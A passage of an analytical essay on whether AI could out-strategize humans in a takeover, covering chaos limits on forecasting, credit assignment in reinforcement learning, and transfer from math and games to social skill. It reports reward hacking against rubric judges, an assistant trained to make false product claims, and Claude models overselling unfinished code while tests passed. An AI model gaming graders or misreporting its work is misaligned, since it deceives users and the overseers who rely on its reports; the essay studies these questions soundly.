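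The argument from chaos doesn't depend on those scores. Sophisticated weather models are far better than simple ones for the next few days, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer, until they do no better than a rule of thumb such as the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect the same in business and politics, where outcomes depend on many people who are hard to predict. They use "chaotic" loosely, mainly to mean that small initial differences grow into large ones.

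A simple calculation shows why this limits the value of skill. Suppose a planner's picture of the world starts with a small error δ, which grows to δe^(λt) after time t, where λ sets the speed of growth. The forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerance Δ. The usable horizon T is then

T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ).

If errors double every six months, a planner who starts with a 1% error and can tolerate 50% can forecast about 34 months ahead. A rival whose initial error is ten times smaller can forecast about 54 months ahead. The tenfold improvement adds only 20 months, and adding another 20 takes another tenfold improvement. The six-month doubling time is invented, because nobody has measured such a rate for politics, and the rate must differ a great deal between questions.

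Better foresight can still be valuable, because in a contest a planner only has to see further than the opponent. One commenter on the essay noted that an army able to forecast the weather a single day further ahead could gain a major advantage. Twenty extra months of foresight would be very valuable in an election campaign. A better theory of events might also lower λ, the rate at which a planner's errors grow. Halving λ would double the first planner's horizon to 68 months, which is more than the tenfold better start achieves. But no amount of skill can remove the world's own unpredictability, which limits how far λ can fall.

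Some long-range trends are also fairly predictable. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued in the comments that results from chaos theory apply to systems that stay within fixed limits, whereas technology and economic output have kept growing for a long time. An AI could work backwards from slow changes like these to decide what to do now. Barak replied that simple rules can capture the predictable part of the future, and the rest is noise that even elaborate rules can't predict. His reply is convincing for trends that everyone can see, such as economic growth, but less so for questions such as which of several new technologies will matter most, where the answer may be predictable but only to someone who understands the subject unusually well.

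Another commenter suggested that extra skill is most valuable at intermediate horizons, because everyone can predict tomorrow fairly well and nobody can predict the distant future. That seems closer to the truth than a general rule of diminishing returns, but it is unclear whether the decisions that matter for a takeover would fall within that middle range.

### Adapting and adding up small advantages

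The calculation assumes that the planner makes one forecast and sticks to it, but real strategists update their forecasts and plans. If errors double every six months but the planner can bring them back to 1% every three months, they never rise above about 1.4%. A sailor can likewise cross an ocean without a weather forecast for the whole voyage. Strategists can also keep their options open by holding money in reserve, making allies on several sides and delaying irreversible decisions.

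One commenter under the essay applied this to AI, arguing that an AI that couldn't foresee events could still accumulate resources useful in almost any future, perhaps without even human-level long-term planning. Edelman asked why such an AI would be likelier to succeed than ambitious people using short-term AI. That's a good question, since keeping money in reserve takes no superhuman insight. Adaptation keeps strategy useful in an unpredictable world, but the advantage goes mostly to whoever notices changes first and responds fastest.

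Small advantages can also add up. Suppose an AI has a 55% chance of winning each of many independent contests, such as negotiations or bids for contracts. It would win a majority of 11 contests about 63% of the time, a majority of 101 about 84%, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9%. So a strategist with a slight advantage can expect to come out ahead over many contests, even if luck mostly decides each one.

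This works much less well when the contests aren't independent, such as when a recession or a scandal affects all of them at once. If every pair of results has a correlation of 0.1, the chance of winning a majority of 101 contests drops from 84% to about 62%. If one event decides every contest, the chance is 55%. An AI's contests might be strongly linked, because its copies could all make the same mistake, and people who caught one copy cheating would become suspicious of the others. Opponents also learn, so an advantage from a clever tactic may disappear once they adopt it.

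An AI that people would shut down after one serious mistake might have to win every contest, so winning a majority wouldn't help. With a 55% chance in each contest, it would win ten in a row about once in 400 attempts. With a 95% chance, it would do so about 60% of the time. Better judgment would therefore be extremely valuable, as long as the outcomes depended mostly on judgment. If they depended mostly on luck, even an excellent strategist might never get near 95%.

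### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the idea of a low ceiling testable. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. This is a high bar for AI, because the trained humans include teams with simple automated tools.

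Narayanan and Kapoor think there are relatively few real-world cognitive tasks in which humans are far from the limit of what is possible. Chess is one, mainly because humans think slowly. In many other tasks, they argue, trained people are already close to the limit, and most of the remaining error is "irreducible", meaning it comes from randomness in the events themselves.

One way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a certain kind of event happens 70% of the time and nobody can know more than that, a perfect forecaster says 70% and still has an average error of 0.21, which is irreducible. A forecaster who says 60% has an average error of 0.22, only 0.01 worse.

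But the limit depends on what a forecaster can find out. If better analysis could divide those events into two equally common types, one that happens 95% of the time and one that happens 45% of the time, the lowest possible average error would fall from 0.21 to about 0.15, because some of the apparent randomness was ignorance. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) makes this objection, saying that people can't tell how random the world is from their own limited understanding. Its example is predicting the shapes of proteins, where human methods levelled off at about 40% accuracy before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%.

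That example shows that people can mistake a limit of their own ability for one set by nature. It is weaker evidence about politics, because a protein doesn't change its shape in response to a forecast. A commenter on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that Narayanan and Kapoor then wrote, argued that people who discover an attempt to predict or steer them will analyse it and change their behaviour. The commenter also invoked theorems about the limits of computation, which the argument doesn't need. Opponents who adapt make strategy harder, but human strategists face them too, and the best still seem to beat average ones.

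The prediction about persuasion has a separate basis. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many tests of AI persuasion put little or nothing at stake for the participants, such as whether to give a £20 bonus to charity. People guard their important interests more carefully than their opinions. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that the prediction is already failing and cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4 often out-argued people. But winning a debate isn't the same as getting someone to act against their own interests. Barak and Edelman are also sceptical of AI manipulation, which they compare to persuading a dog to give up a bone. A commenter answered that a person is much better at this than another dog, because a person can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more. A good persuader may similarly succeed by changing what seems to be in someone's interest.

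Scott Alexander, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that he had found no "decisive refutation" of this prediction. He considers forecasting a good test of it. If AI reaches the level of the best humans and stops there, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research. He expects to have a good idea of the answer by mid-2027 and a decisive answer by mid-2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI had probably matched superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, by July 2026. Parity alone doesn't show whether AI will stop at the level of the best humans or surpass it.

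Narayanan and Kapoor have continued to defend their general view. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) warned that readers who came round to it because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them might have misunderstood it. Their prediction rests on how random events are, so a weak model does little to confirm it. In May 2026, in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology* like their essay, they and three colleagues acknowledged growing evidence of AI agents working on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. That evidence somewhat weakens Barak and Edelman's picture of AI as a maker of short, self-contained products, though Barak had expected such agents to work in small steps whose progress people could understand.

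### A ceiling would last longer than a lag

A low ceiling on what strategic skill can achieve would protect people even after AI caught up with them and the lag ended, because even an AI better than every human strategist would gain little from its extra skill. Someone who accepts Barak and Edelman's argument therefore has less reason to care when AI will match human strategists, and has reason to be reassured even if the lag is short or never happens.

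But when neither side can gain much from better planning, other advantages decide the contest. Barak and Edelman imagine a world in which those advantages are spread among many competitors, all with advanced AI and none dominant. If one AI system instead controlled far better technology than anyone else, the limited gains from strategy would make it harder for people to compensate with clever politics.

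The same limit would apply to the people trying to keep AI under control. A government that needs three years to negotiate a treaty on AI has to guess what the technology will look like when the treaty takes effect, so it would do better with rules it could revise quickly.

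## Why strategic judgment is hard to train

Even if better strategy is valuable, Premise 3 of the lag argument is that developers have no good way to train it directly, because a model improves only if the training signal separates its good choices from its bad ones. Researchers call the task of working out which choices led to an outcome the credit assignment problem. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most real decisions bring feedback that is noisy, late and uninformative about causes. Feedback on strategy has all of these faults. Outcomes are sparse (one result may follow hundreds of decisions), often delayed by years, and confounded by luck, rivals and changed conditions.

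### One result for many decisions

A policy is a model's rule for choosing actions. In a situation x it gives each possible action a a probability π(a | x), which depends on the model's weights θ. The basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, shifts the weights in the direction that should raise J, the average total reward. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula as follows, apart from a discount for later rewards:

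∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | xₜ) · (Gₜ − V(xₜ)) ]

E is an average over many attempts, and the sum runs over the steps t of each attempt. ∇ log π(aₜ | xₜ) is the change in the weights that would make the action at step t more likely. Gₜ is the reward the model collects from step t on, and V(xₜ) is the reward it usually collects from that situation. The algorithm makes an action more likely if the reward that follows is higher than usual, and less likely if it is lower.

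When the only reward comes at the end, Gₜ is the same number at every step. Suppose an AI runs an election campaign of 100 decisions and gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing. After a win, the algorithm makes all 100 decisions more likely, including the blunders. On average the updates still favor better decisions, because blunders are more common in losing campaigns, but the errors take many campaigns to cancel out. If the decisions are independent and matter equally, each accounts for only 1% of the variation in the final margin. Detecting one decision's effect would then take about 780 campaigns, at the usual standard of an 80% chance of finding a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 1,000 decisions, it would take about 7,800. Both figures assume the AI sees the margin; if it learned only who won, it would need more campaigns.

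The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) describes the same problem as a shortage of information. A pass or a fail gives a model at most one bit, the information in a single yes or no. Even late in pretraining, a model can learn about three bits from every token (a word or piece of a word). In reinforcement learning on long tasks, it may have to write a million tokens to get one bit, and on month-long projects it would get at most one bit a month. It gets a full bit only if it succeeds about half the time. Ambitious strategies mostly fail, and a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts gets about 0.08 bits per attempt.

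But some bits are much more useful than others. Learning whether a plan worked is more useful than learning the exact wording of a hasty website comment, as models also do in pretraining. Rewards for partial success can carry more than one bit, and reinforcement learning has made models very good at mathematics despite the limit.

Researchers are also finding better ways to divide a single reward among the steps of an attempt. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the model writes summaries of its work that cite the steps it considers critical, and the algorithm compares those steps across successful and failed attempts at the same task. This beat the strongest rival methods on difficult search and research questions. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty at each step to decide how far to judge that step separately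 from the whole attempt, and reports gains on simulated household and shopping tasks. Engineers can therefore reduce the problem of sparse rewards, but only for tasks they can repeat many times, such as searching for a fact, and not for tasks like negotiating a treaty.

### Results that take years

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new policy that succeeds 55% of the time is better than an old one that succeeds 50% of the time. By the same statistical standard, the number of outcomes needed for each policy is

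n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.55 · 0.45 + 0.50 · 0.50) / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 1,560.

It takes 26 hours to get 1,560 outcomes one after another if each takes a minute, and more than 3,000 years if each takes two years.

Running the cases side by side would cut this to two years, but only if there are enough comparable cases. A company with thousands of customers could try two ways of negotiating contract renewals and see which worked better when the contracts came up. There are only about 200 national governments, and testing a plan for winning over one of them would provide little evidence about a plan for another. So the obstacle is much worse for high politics than for ordinary commerce.

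Small improvements also take more outcomes to detect than large ones. Telling a 70% success rate from 50% takes only about 90 outcomes. An AI that began as a poor strategist could make its first gains from modest data, then slow down as it approached expert level, where the remaining differences are small. This is some support for a lag, since the lag lasts until AI passes those experts. Training adds up many small, noisy adjustments, so each one doesn't have to be a proven improvement, but there must be enough outcomes for the noise to average out.

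Delay also makes the data stale. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company Cursor trains its programming model, Composer, on users' reactions. Users usually respond within an hour, and Cursor can release a new version every five hours, so the feedback is about the version in training. Feedback about older versions is harder to learn from. If a strategy took two years to play out, the feedback would be about a model that its developers had replaced many times. Even with quick reactions, Cursor needs large batches of data to see progress. In one round of tests, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

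Some tasks become easier to check with time. A memo predicting how a competitor will respond to a price cut may be impossible to grade today but easy to grade in six months. A developer who keeps the memo can use the outcome for training then, as developers already do with forecasting questions that have been resolved. But other strategic questions never get a clear answer. If a government builds up its army and no war follows, nobody can be sure that the buildup prevented one.

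### Luck, rivals and changed conditions

Mesnard and colleagues illustrate confounding with a child, Alice, who joins a football game among strangers. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is excellent and scores the winning goal. The policy-gradient formula would make all of Alice's mistakes more likely, because her team won. Subtracting the expected result does not fix this, because before the game Alice had no reason to expect Megan to be better than average.

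Mesnard and colleagues propose judging Alice's play with hindsight. Once she knows how good Megan is, she can see that her team would probably have won anyway, and should learn little from the victory. The hindsight information must not include anything Alice caused, or it would hide the effects of her play. If such information explained three quarters of the variation in results, the 1,560 outcomes in the earlier example would fall to roughly 390. At two years per plan, that is still nearly 800 years of plans. In politics, it is also often unclear what a leader caused. A rival may have collapsed by luck or because of the leader's patient work against them.

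*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) compares a new method with standard ones on an artificial task that separates skill from luck. The agent makes 100 choices, and the first leads either to a branch where the last choice decides the reward or to one where no later choice matters. Without added noise, several standard methods do as well as the new one or better. With heavy noise, all the methods do worse, but the new one does best because it compares the actual outcome with the one another choice would have produced under the same noise, so the noise cancels out. A programmer can calculate both outcomes for an artificial task, but historians argue about how an election would have gone if a campaign had chosen differently.

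Mesnard and colleagues also observe that as tasks get longer and involve more agents, any one action affects a smaller and smaller share of the outcome. Rivals also learn, which changes the success rate a developer is trying to measure. Collecting more data over a longer period can therefore mean averaging over conditions that no longer exist.

### Reed's case for practice in the real world

Tom Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that difficulties like these would keep automated AI research from quickly producing AI that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Reed thinks an AI improving itself inside a data centre would get better at tests while learning little about running a large company or winning an election. It would need practice, which would require companies to deploy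 it in the real economy, a slow and expensive process.

Reed infers the need for practice from how companies train models now. At Mechanize, which builds training tasks for reinforcement learning, an engineer spends about a week on each task to correct one observed failure in a leading model. If skills spread easily from one task to another, companies presumably wouldn't pay for this. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since a company may pay for that week because it is quicker than waiting for a more general improvement. The inference also doesn't establish how much deployment would be enough. Cursor gets practice from real users many times a day. Reed's argument is strongest when applied to an AI that is cut off from the world, and weaker for one that millions of people already use at work, although most of that work has little to do with high politics.

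Reed argues that for most tasks, the internet contains descriptions, commentary and advice but no record of anyone doing the task. Code is the exception, because the text is the work itself. Training a model on advice about strategy is like training a chess program on commentary without the games. Even learning to predict a Robert Caro biography perfectly would not enable a model to become president.

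This is less clear for politics than for, say, surgery. Politicians and diplomats do much of their work in words, and archives hold their speeches, letters, cables and minutes, which record the work itself as well as describing it. Reed allows a partial exception for some marketing, communications and legal work. But the political archives mostly lack the private reasoning behind each move, the options nobody tried, and a reliable verdict on which moves helped.

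Some kinds of judgment can be trained on outcomes that are already recorded. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) made 720,341 pairs of scientific papers from the same field and period and trained models to pick the one that other researchers had cited more. A medium-sized model's accuracy rose from 72% to 83% on papers published after those in its training data. Judging which research will matter is slow and open to dispute, so this is good evidence that past outcomes can train judgment without anyone waiting for new ones. But citations measure attention as well as quality, and the papers in a pair don't react to each other, as rivals in a strategic contest do. Tong and colleagues could also draw on 2.1 million papers. There have been far fewer comparable wars or coalition talks, and a model's pretraining data may already include how the famous ones ended.

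Reed finally argues that simulation cannot fill the gap, because some of the necessary information does not exist yet. People reveal what they want by what they buy, accept or vote for, and until they have done so no simulator can contain their preferences. Reed calls this point "Hayekian", after the economist Friedrich Hayek, though he notes that Ludwig von Mises made it first. He describes this part of his argument as speculative. It is convincing about particular facts, such as whether customers will like a new product, but less convincing about skill. A new ambassador doesn't know what the host government will accept either, and gets the job for being good at finding out. An AI might learn to find out by practising on thousands of invented governments with different preferences.

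Reed anticipates a version of this reply, in which an AI leaves the data centre with an extraordinary ability to learn as it goes. He answers that researchers could not tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems to test it on. That seems right, but a sample of real problems is a weaker requirement than practice at every job. A reader of the essay objected similarly, expecting companies to deploy AI first in the easiest industries and models to generalise better as the data came in. Reed does not claim that the barrier is permanent. He opens with a warning about "bombastic claims" and thinks the world will almost certainly look nothing like normal in 50 years.

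### AI judges and human ratings

If real outcomes take too long, a developer can use a judge's opinion instead. Commonly, the developer gives an AI judge a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric for a business plan might ask whether the plan considers how competitors would respond.

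Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models this way on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger AI models check the marks. When a model started to get credit for a criterion, they counted that gain as wrongly credited if all three checkers rejected it. With a weak judge, the share of wrongly credited gains rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The judge often accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or gave credit for a claim the answer never made. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

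The rubric remained a problem even with a better judge. After a model was trained with the strong judge, AI judges using the rubric preferred it to the original model, but equally strong judges without the rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and worse overall. Rubrics reward things a judge can find in the text, so a model learns to include more of them.

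*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length among the tricks that sway AI judges. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes removing some criteria at random at each training step so that a model can't rely on a fixed template. This makes a rubric harder to game but doesn't add considerations that the rubric's writers missed. Medical experts mostly know what a good answer contains, but people writing a rubric for ending a war would be guessing. A plan could discuss the enemy's likely response at length and still predict it wrongly.

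Human raters have a related weakness, because they also have to judge advice before they see where it leads. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant on ratings that customers gave right after the conversation. Satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of the purchases fell, eventually below that of buying nothing. The assistant had learned to make false claims, for example that a television had the high resolution a customer wanted. When customers saw how the purchase turned out before giving their ratings, both satisfaction and real value rose.

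An AI model played the customers in training, though a study with real people also favoured the later ratings. Most of the outcomes were simulated too, which was easy because a table listed the features of every product. Liang and colleagues show that even an inaccurate simulation can help if the assistant's words cannot influence it, because the assistant then gains nothing by raising false hopes. A political adviser trained this way might become more honest, but it would not learn from the simulated outcomes anything about politics that the simulator got wrong.

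### Simulated people

A more ambitious substitute is a simulated world in which a model acts and others respond. Self-play works well in games partly because the rules determine the true result. A simulation of people has no such rules, so its quality depends on how closely the simulated people resemble real ones.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people deal with an AI customer service agent and compared them with 31 AI models playing the same customers. The best model scored 76 out of 100 for resemblance to people, while people compared with one another scored about 93. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their information at once and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often than it did with people. They also rated the service too generously. More capable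 models were not reliably better at imitating customers.

This can severely affect training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users, then tested them with 283 real people. The assistant trained with a model told to play a user was no better than before training, winning 51% of comparisons with the original. The assistant trained with a model that had learned from real users' messages won 58%. Using a larger model as the simulated user helped only when that model was trained on real messages.

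This supports Reed's suspicion of invented people, but it also shows a way round his objection. Records of past behaviour made the simulation good enough to improve the assistant's performance with new people, and more computing power made it better still. But the conversations were at most five exchanges long, and the users wanted help, whereas a rival has reasons to bluff and to behave differently from last time. Companies also have far fewer records of ministers deciding whether to break an alliance than the millions they have of people talking to chatbots.

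### Learning to look successful

Imperfect grading may already have affected leading models. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work, skipped the harder parts of a task and failed to mention problems, mostly on large, difficult tasks that a program could not easily check. He calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that it comes mainly from reinforcement learning on tasks where the grader could not tell good work from work that only looked good.

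In one of Greenblatt's examples, Opus 4.5 was asked to change how a whole program handled waiting and interruptions. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed, and the model described the result as an "additive approach". When asked directly whether it had made the change, it said it had not.

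Using a second AI as a reviewer helped, but the first AI's write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that failed work had succeeded. Attempts that cheated could look better to a reviewer while achieving less. This should be harder to catch in a five-year plan for a company than in code, which someone can eventually run. Training on such plans could produce a model whose plans impress readers but work no better than before.

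The evidence is mostly one person's experience with two models that are no longer the newest, on unusually hard tasks. Greenblatt says it is sometimes unclear whether a failure came from bad motives or lack of ability. He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, and a 45% chance that it would be virtually gone. But he thought it very likely to persist on tasks so hard to check that human experts often disagree about them, and strategy is plainly one of those tasks.

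This both supports and weakens the lag argument. A model that learns to satisfy graders without doing the work is not learning strategy, but it is practicing persuasion, which is a social skill, and it is rewarded as soon as it convinces a grader. Premise 3 combines strategic and social skill, but the obstacles to training them differ. A company can often tell within minutes whether a listener agreed to a request, and it can observe this millions of times, while it may take ten years to find out whether an alliance was wise. The premise is therefore considerably stronger for long-range strategy than for short conversations.

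### Uncheckable tasks or weak attempts

People may also call a task uncheckable because the attempts they have seen were too poor to grade. In 2026 a researcher tested this idea by asking 12 models, released over about three years, to reproduce an AI debate experiment that Irving, Christiano and Amodei published in 2018. In the experiment, two debaters take turns revealing a total of six pixels of a handwritten digit to a small program, which tries to recognise the digit from those pixels alone. One debater argues for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and both use a search procedure to choose their moves. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and gave each model three attempts.

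Models met more of the experiment's requirements over about three years, starting with GPT-3.5. Nearly every attempt before GPT-5 still failed overall, so a test that recorded only success or failure made the ability seem to appear suddenly with GPT-5. GPT-4 built neither half of the experiment correctly. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 came close, but made subtle errors such as a missing minus sign that turned the two opponents into partners. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded.

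The researcher adds that in 2023 the attempts were so bad that a grader could hardly have ranked them, so the task would have looked unsuitable for reinforcement learning. Once models could produce partly correct versions, a grader could use the same 14 requirements to tell better attempts from worse ones. Some strategic tasks might change in the same way. If every plan an AI writes for a company is hopeless, experts can't usefully rank them, but once some are sensible, experts can rank them and developers can use the ranking in training.

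It is doubtful how far this extends to politics. The evidence comes from a single task with a published solution, so the researcher could write the list of requirements from a known right answer. Most of the work was code, which anyone can run to see what it does. The debaters opposed each other inside a program that followed fixed rules, and no outside rival was trying to make the reproduction fail. A negotiator who listed 14 requirements for a peace agreement could meet 13 and still fail because one side never intended to stop fighting. Nobody would know beforehand whether the list included the requirement that mattered.

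Better attempts also don't shorten the wait for real outcomes. They help experts reject bad plans, which could bring an AI up to roughly the level of the experts grading it. To surpass them, the AI would need a way to find out when the experts were wrong.

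## Whether training on mathematics and code carries over to social and strategic tasks

Slow feedback would matter much less if developers didn't have to train models on strategy directly. They already train models on huge numbers of math and coding problems, and a model that learns to work through a hard proof might also get better at working through a negotiation. Premise 4 of the lag argument is that such transfer is too weak to close the gap. The best evidence comes from experiments that change a model's training and measure how its other abilities change. A frontier model's results in negotiation games can't show whether transfer occurred, because its developers trained it on many things at once.

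### What a sound test needs

A researcher testing for transfer has to measure the same model before and after training, since two finished models may differ in other ways, such as size and data. The model also needs a fair starting score. A base model, which has had only pretraining, often loses points because it doesn't give its answer in the expected form. Almost any further training can fix that, and the higher score then looks like transfer even though the model has gained no new skill.

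A test of whether training carries over needs tasks unlike the training data and a check for shortcuts, which are patterns that give away the answer. For example, if the correct option is usually the longest one, a model can score well without understanding the questions. A researcher can catch this by testing the same knowledge in another form, or by checking whether the model still does worse on hard questions than on easy ones.

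### Rival explanations of transfer

Reasoning may be one general ability, which would make premise 4 false. Training on mathematics should then raise scores on nearly everything that takes thought, including negotiation, and training on negotiation should raise scores in mathematics.

Alternatively, different tasks may share sub-skills, such as searching through options, considering cases one by one and correcting one's own mistakes. Training on mathematics should then help with the parts of strategy that use these skills, such as finding the best of many possible deals, but do little to help predict how an offended minister will react. This would make Premise 4 partly true.

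The explanation that allows the least transfer is that training helps only on tasks with a similar structure. Practice at haggling over a used car would help with haggling over rent, but practice at algebra would not help with either. If this explanation is right, Premise 4 is true and developers would have to train strategy directly, which is difficult.

### From mathematics to other tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on the same mathematics problems. One copy received rewards for correct answers (reinforcement learning). Two others learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning).

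Reinforcement learning raised the average mathematics score from 27.7% to 53.8%. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation, the average rose from 45.7% to 53.2%. The copies that imitated solutions also improved at mathematics, but their averages on these four tests fell to 29.0% and 21.1%. The training method therefore matters a good deal, and frontier developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which did better here.

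To measure transfer, Huan and colleagues divide the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics:

transfer index = 100 × (average relative gain elsewhere) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

The copy trained by reinforcement learning had an index of 29.3 on the tests that need little reasoning. Most of this comes from the conversation test, where the base model got only 10% right and the trained copy 28%, and without that test the index would be about 5. The result closest to strategy is on a planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The copies that imitated solutions did slightly better, at around 69%, so the base model may have been failing for some shallow reason that either kind of training could fix.

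None of Huan and colleagues' tests includes another agent who responds, so they can't show whether mathematics helps with social or strategic tasks. *Social-R1* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on eight tests of social understanding. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters averaged 65.0% when told to reason step by step. A Llama model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of R1, its model known for mathematics and code, averaged 68.9%, doing better on five tests and worse on three. The comparison is rough because the two models come from different releases of Llama and DeepSeek's training data were not purely technical. The small gain is consistent with technical reasoning sharing some sub-skills with social understanding, but it is less than one would expect if both relied on a single general ability.

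### From games to mathematics

In self-play, a model plays a game against a copy of itself. The rules determine who won, so the reward is verifiable, and the opponent improves as fast as the model does. Self-play would be an efficient way to train strategy if the skills a model learned in games carried over outside them.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained several small models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a simple trading negotiation. They then gave the models eight academic tests, six of them in mathematics. The average score of a base model with 4 billion parameters rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, though the self-play included no mathematics problems. Two larger base models gained 10.1 and 8.0 points.

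The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so the training algorithm compares each result with the usual result for that game and player position. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning within about 200 training steps. A model trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from never winning to winning 62.5% of its games, but it gained less on the academic tests, probably because it was learning that one opponent's weaknesses.

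Liu and colleagues used another AI model to look for common patterns of reasoning in the games and the mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. This fits the idea of shared sub-skills, since mathematics problems often require working through separate cases but less often require weighing risks and rewards.

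Part of the gain, however, was probably just learning to answer properly. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the untrained base model won fewer games of tic-tac-toe and poker than a player choosing moves at random. The ordinary instruction-tuned version of the model, which had no training on these games, won 46.2% of the time in the trading negotiation. Training the base model on tic-tac-toe alone, a game without any talking, raised its win rate in the negotiation from 15.6% to 30.5%, so even with this apparent transfer to a social task, it won less often than the instruction-tuned version. When Liu and colleagues trained a model that could already reason at length, its average on the academic tests rose by only 1.4 points.

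Later work also found modest gains. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, added a cooperative card game to the training of a 4-billion-parameter model. The model improved by up to 28.7% on harder versions of the training games, but its score on academic tests when working alone rose only from 60.7% to 62.8%, and its score on hard science questions fell. The benefit was larger when copies of the model worked together on the questions. Models trained on competitive games did best when the copies argued with one another, while the model trained on the cooperative game did best when they collaborated. This suggests that skills carry over because the tasks have a similar structure.

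In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI write 26 new games to test whether training on a wider variety of games would help. A 4-billion-parameter base model first imitated a larger model's play, which raised its average on 13 academic tests from 45.5% to 62.5%. Self-play then raised it to 64.9%. Across four models, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. Imitating the larger model on ordinary reasoning problems instead gave an average of 60.8%, so most of the gain from imitation did not depend on games.

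Variety did help, raising the average from 59.1% with four families of games to 63.5% with 23 when the amount of training data was held constant. This supports Ryan Greenblatt's expectation that training on a wide variety of tasks will carry over fairly well. But what carried over depended on the games' content. Compared with the three games that Liu and colleagues had used, the new ones mainly improved mathematics, which Li and colleagues attribute to the arithmetic that many of them require. *Stratagem* (2026), another project on self-play, similarly argues that a reward for winning may teach tricks such as "King beats Queen" that are useless elsewhere.

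There is also some evidence that training on social interaction carries over to other tasks. *MARO* (2026) reports that training models in simulated societies typically improved their mathematics and instruction-following scores by 2.5 to 3.3 points, and that complex social settings helped more than simple ones.

All of these experiments test transfer from games or social life to academic tests, while premise 4 concerns transfer in the opposite direction. The direction would hardly matter if reasoning were one general ability, but it could matter a lot if transfer depends on the sub-skills that tasks share. Poker requires arithmetic, for example, but solving an equation doesn't require predicting an opponent's moves. Practice against opponents could therefore improve a model's mathematics even if practice at mathematics taught it very little about opponents.

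### Training on puzzles about other minds

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and other mental states to oneself and others. Psychologists often test it with stories about false beliefs. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk without her noticing. To predict what Noor will do, a reader has to track both what she believes and what is in the pitcher. Harder puzzles involve what one character thinks another believes, with up to four layers of belief.

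Theory-of-mind puzzles have definite answers, so they can supply a verifiable reward. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on different combinations of three puzzle collections. The model became very good at the kinds of puzzle it practised, with accuracy on one collection rising from 27% to 91.5%. But on a fourth collection, held out of training, the trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, about the same as the original model, which scored 59.2% when told to reason step by step.

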